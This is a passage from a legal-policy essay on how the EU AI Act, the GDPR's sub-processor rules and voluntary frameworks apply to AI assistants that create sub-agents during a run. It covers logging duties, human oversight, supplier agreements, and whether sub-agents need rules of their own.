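The last of these can apply unexpectedly to users of general office assistants. If the provider sold its assistant for correspondence and bookkeeping, the clerk's request for credit checks could make the agency the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to document, test and log it. The original provider would normally have to help by providing technical documents and explaining known failures. Under the Omnibus, it is excused if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk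 one, which could leave the agency with no practical way to perform its duties.

Run-time creation complicates this further, because the clerk may ask only for "a shortlist of suitable tenants" and the orchestrator may then create a sub-agent to check their credit. It is unclear whether the agency has then changed the system's purpose, or whether the provider sold a system whose purpose was high-risk from the start. The provider can avoid this ambiguity by denying the assistant access to credit data.

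It is similarly unclear whether creating a sub-agent counts as a substantial modification, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the provider assessed its orchestrator's ability to create sub-agents within fixed limits on tools and models, it can argue that it planned for each new one. That argument is weaker if sub-agents can connect to tools that nobody had assessed.

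*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main difficulties for agents. It concludes that a high-risk system whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This approach suits systems that create sub-agents at run time because, although a provider cannot list the sub-agents in advance, it can list every tool and account they could use.

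### Logs and who has to keep them

The logging rule is short. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a copy of the Act with dates added, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
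- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it. For every other use, including the credit check, the provider has to decide which events are relevant.

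There is a good case for including briefs in the log, because without them it cannot show where the clerk's exception was lost. The applicant's data and final score would show that a disputed debt had lowered the score, but not that the clerk had asked the assistant to ignore it. A provider might argue that the data and score are enough to reveal a risk. OpenTelemetry's default trace seems to record too little on either view, because it leaves out both instructions and messages.

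Keeping the logs is a separate duty. Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. The provider's duty has the same limit, according to the official text copied in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

Control can be divided in a way that leaves a gap:

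| Record of the credit check | Who controls it | Who must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's file and the clerk's request | The agency, if it saves them | The agency, if they form part of the automatic logs |
| Orchestrator's trace, including the briefs | The provider | The provider |
| Model's exact input and output, if only the model developer stores them | The model developer | Nobody under these two rules |

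The provider can close the gap by saving the input and output itself or by requiring the model developer to keep them. Encryption makes control harder to define, since a company that holds a brief only as ciphertext, as Codex users did, cannot use it as a record. Six months may also be too short, because the law requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and an applicant might take longer to discover why a landlord turned them down.

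### Oversight that has to be effective

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's side, which includes assigning competent people, following the provider's instructions and reporting risks.

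These articles do not require a person to watch every sub-agent or approve every action. This is sensible because people who face a long series of approval requests miss most of the dangerous ones. But the word "effectively" should rule out approval that only makes the clerk a moral crumple zone, as when the clerk approves a list of applicants and scores that leaves out the disputed debts.

Jenkins and colleagues say effective oversight requires four things: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and remedying problems. The IAPP article calls for similar evidence, including a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves, and warns that an organisation chart is no substitute. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) reports that a forthcoming European standard,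 EN 18229-1, will turn the legal duties into engineering methods. Until it appears, providers have little official guidance on what effective oversight of a swarm would involve.

Besanson, whose SARC design enforces rules while agents run, argues that controls that exist only in documents, prompts or later reviews are "structurally late" for legal duties. For the credit check, the software could hold every rejection until a person had seen the disputed debts and made a decision. Besanson concedes that following SARC does not certify a system as lawful, because someone still has to translate the law into the right rule.

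### Models chosen during the run

The company that sells an AI assistant is the provider of the whole system and is responsible for it, even when the orchestrator chooses a different model for each sub-agent. The difficulty is in the company's relations with the suppliers of those models.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each third party whose models, tools or services the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name and made breaches punishable by fines. If an orchestrator can call models from eight companies, the provider therefore needs agreements with all eight before the first run, even if the orchestrator rarely uses some of them.

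Free, open-source tools are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but open-source general-purpose models are not. A provider that downloads such a model and runs it on its own computers therefore seems to need a written agreement with a company it may never have contacted. The model's standard licence is a kind of written agreement, but it is unlikely to provide for technical help. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers, which could help small providers.

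The duty is also less clear further down the chain. If the provider buys a service such as Sakana AI's Fugu, which calls other companies' models and conceals which ones, it can make an agreement with Sakana AI. The text could also require agreements with the hidden suppliers, since their models are "used" in the high-risk system. On a narrower reading, the provider needs an agreement only with its direct supplier. In either case, the provider would struggle to show that it had the information it needed about models it couldn't name.

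#### Who supervises the system

The choice of models can also affect which authority supervises a system. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both, with exceptions for some sectors. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would ordinarily supervise OpenAI's Codex, which runs on OpenAI's models, while a national authority would supervise the letting agency's assistant, which is built on another company's model. The regulation doesn't specify which authority is responsible if an orchestrator uses its provider's own model for one sub-agent and a competitor's for the next.

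For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to explain a system, provide access to it, and retain data and documents. It can also inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties. A retention order would preserve the briefs in a disputed run only if the company had recorded them and not yet deleted them.

#### Powers over the models themselves

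Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. This documentation is a good place to disclose that a model tends to leave out conditions when it briefs sub-agents.

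Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. According to the Commission's guidance, a model's autonomy and tool use can help determine whether it belongs in this group, and its developer must consider how people use it in agents. These rules would be relevant to a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face. They offer little to an applicant who lost a flat, because they cover what a model could do in general rather than what happened in one run.

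### The data protection rule on unseen delegates

The closest existing rule on hidden delegation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act and is not specific to AI. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the rent task, the letting agency is the controller and the provider is its processor.

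Article 28 governs what happens when a processor wants to pass data to another processor, usually called a sub-processor:

1. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation in advance, either for a specific company or in general.
2. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce any addition or replacement so that the controller can object.
3. The processor must bind the sub-processor by contract to the same data protection duties.
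4. If the sub-processor fails in those duties, the original processor remains fully liable to the controller.

This is close to what the letting agency would want from an orchestrator, including conditions that pass down the chain and a company at the top that cannot shift blame to the one below. But the law defines a processor as a person or organisation, so an AI sub-agent is never one. Three hundred sub-agents running on one company's servers still involve only one processor. If an orchestrator calls models from three companies, there may be three sub-processors.

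#### When a model's developer is a sub-processor

The requirements depend on whether another company handles the tenants' data on the agency's behalf, not on whether a person or an orchestrator chose the model.

| How the assistant uses a model | Sub-processor |
|---|---|
| The provider runs a downloaded model on its own computers | None, because the model is only software |
| The provider runs a downloaded model on rented servers | The hosting company |
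| The provider sends briefs to the model developer's servers | The model developer |
| A cloud company runs the model, and its developer cannot see the data | The cloud company |
| A routing service forwards briefs to other companies' models | The routing service and each company that receives data |
| The agency connects its own account with a model developer | Usually none, because the developer is then the agency's own processor |

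The table assumes that each company uses the data only to provide the service. A model developer that also used the letters to train models for its own purposes would be a controller for that use. Authorisation under Article 28 would not cover that use, and disclosing the letters for it would need a separate legal basis.

The first row differs from the AI Act, under which the provider of a high-risk system seems to need a written agreement even for a model it runs itself. The GDPR protects personal data, and a company that published a model but never receives a tenant's name has none to protect. The AI Act aims to ensure that the provider knows enough about the model to use it safely.

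#### Authorising a pool

Article 28 allows an orchestrator to choose models at run time as long as the agency has authorised the companies that supply them. If the provider lists six companies and the agency approves them, the orchestrator may choose freely among them. A clause that allowed "any suitable AI company" would not be enough, because the agency could not object to a particular one. The provider of a service that adds new models within weeks of their release might have to notify the agency several times a year.

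The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, advised in an October 2024 opinion that controllers should have the names of all their processors and sub-processors readily available, however long the chain. A tenant may also be entitled to the names. The EU Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a person can normally ask a controller to identify the actual recipients of their data, and processors count as recipients. An agency could not give a complete answer if its assistant ran on a service with a secret pool. A list of every company that might have received the data would be better than nothing, but the court allowed controllers to give categories of recipients instead of names only in limited cases, such as when they cannot identify the recipients.

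Article 28 may help the agency see the briefs. A processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and it must give the controller the information needed to show compliance. Contracts often treat what a customer enters into a service as an instruction, so the agency could argue that the clerk's exception was an instruction, that the assistant broke it, and that the provider must hand over enough of the record to explain how. This argument is untested for sub-agents, but it doesn't depend on the task being high-risk, and the law is already in force.

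The rule covers only personal data, so it would not have protected PocketOS's business records unless they contained such data. It also controls which companies receive data but sets few limits on what an agent may do with a mail account or a database, so an agency with a complete and accurate list of sub-processors could still send the wrong demand.

### Guidance outside the AI Act

Regulators and standards bodies elsewhere have mostly chosen voluntary guidance:

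| Document or programme | Does it bind? | Does it cover agents that create agents? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) | No | It covers agents that supervise others, with no separate section on creating them | Limits on agents' access and autonomy, accountable people, technical controls, informed users |
| The UK Information Commissioner's Office's report on agentic AI (January 2026) | No, but UK data protection law does | It discusses supply chains of agents, with no separate rule | Clear controller and processor roles, narrow purposes, only the data that is needed |
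| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative (February 2026) | No | It is working on agents' identity and authority, with no rule yet | Help in developing voluntary standards for secure agents that can work together |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Only if a contract or law requires it | No | A management system with risk assessments, event logs and agreed responsibilities with suppliers |
| The 2026 oversight report of FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms | The report adds no duties, but FINRA's rules bind its members | No specific rule | Tracking of agents' actions, limits on access, decisions about where a person must step in |

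Singapore's framework is the most useful of these for the letting agency because it addresses agents directly. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and giving each agent an identity linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. In the rent task, this would separate the ledger reader from the sender and link both to the clerk. A provider can ignore the framework without penalty, although a court might one day treat such guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

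The British regulator's report is an early view of the technology and not formal guidance. But its central point, that an organisation remains responsible for how the agents it uses handle personal data, has legal force. The UK has its own version of Article 28, so the analysis of sub-processors is much the same there.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the easiest to misread. An auditor can certify that a company has a sound process for managing AI, but the certificate doesn't cover any particular run or guarantee that the provider keeps its briefs. The standard is also separate from the European quality-management standard published in October 2026, so following it doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. A customer should treat the certificate as a reason to ask more detailed questions.

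An old record-keeping rule in US finance might cover sub-agents without mentioning them. Brokerage firms must keep copies of communications about their business, including internal ones, usually for three years. If a manager e-mails a colleague to prepare an offer for every client except those who have complained, the firm has to keep the message. It is unsettled whether the firm must also keep the same instruction when an orchestrator sends it to a sub-agent. The practical reason for keeping it is the same, since both messages show what the recipient was told to do. But a group of agents may send thousands of trivial messages for each important one, and storing them all would be expensive.

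### Do sub-agents need rules of their own?

The first argument against new rules is that existing law already makes companies responsible. The provider is responsible for its whole system, the deployer for how it uses the system, and a processor for its sub-processors. Creating another 300 sub-agents doesn't create a new legal person or remove any of these duties. A rule about sub-agents could even do harm by suggesting that they are separate from the system and that the provider is less responsible for them.

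Such a rule would also be hard to write. A provider could replace three sub-agents with one agent that receives three sets of instructions in turn, and lose the clerk's exception in the same way. If the law covered only the first design, providers would choose the second. A rule about effects, such as a duty to keep evidence of every instruction that leads to an outside action, would cover both. The EU's main rules on logs and oversight haven't taken effect yet, so nobody has seen whether they fail. Jenkins and colleagues take a cautious position for similar reasons. They see regulation as already present, and describe the task as making its scattered, role-based duties work across the supply chain.

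Supporters of new rules can answer that most existing duties apply to things a company identifies before the run, such as the intended purpose, the assessed design, the list of suppliers or the authorised sub-processors. An AI system that creates sub-agents during the run makes important decisions, such as how to word a brief, after all those checks. A company could therefore pass every check and still be unable to explain the result.

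The rent task falls below the threshold for the AI Act's logging duty, even though the assistant can write to tenants in the agency's name. For high-risk tasks, the Act doesn't say whether the log must include briefs, and each company has to keep only the logs it controls. Older systems are exempt until their design changes. These gaps come from the wording of the law, so waiting until 2027 will not close them.

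*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk systems with untraceable drift cannot comply with present law. This conclusion can be used to defend the law or to criticise it. If these systems cannot comply, the law is already strict enough to keep them off the market. But a law that providers can satisfy only by avoiding a widely used design does little to help them make that design safe, and a provider may not realise that its system does not comply.

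The case for giving sub-agents a new legal status is weak, because company responsibility already covers the problems it would solve. A specific record-keeping duty has a much stronger case. For each sub-agent whose work leads to an action outside the system, a rule could require the provider to record which agent started it, its brief, its model and its permissions, and to keep that record for as long as someone might reasonably complain. The burden would be modest for a three-agent task. For a swarm, the duty could exclude sub-agents whose work never influenced an outside action, though the provider would need good traces to identify them.

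Part of this would not require new legislation. The AI Act already directs the Commission to issue guidelines on the articles about logging, oversight, suppliers and deployers, and these could state that a brief is a relevant event. The unfinished standards could specify a format for logging it. But neither can extend the logging duty to systems the Act does not class as high-risk. For the rent task, the agency would have to rely on the GDPR and its contract with the provider unless lawmakers also tied the duty to what an agent can do, such as sending letters or moving money.
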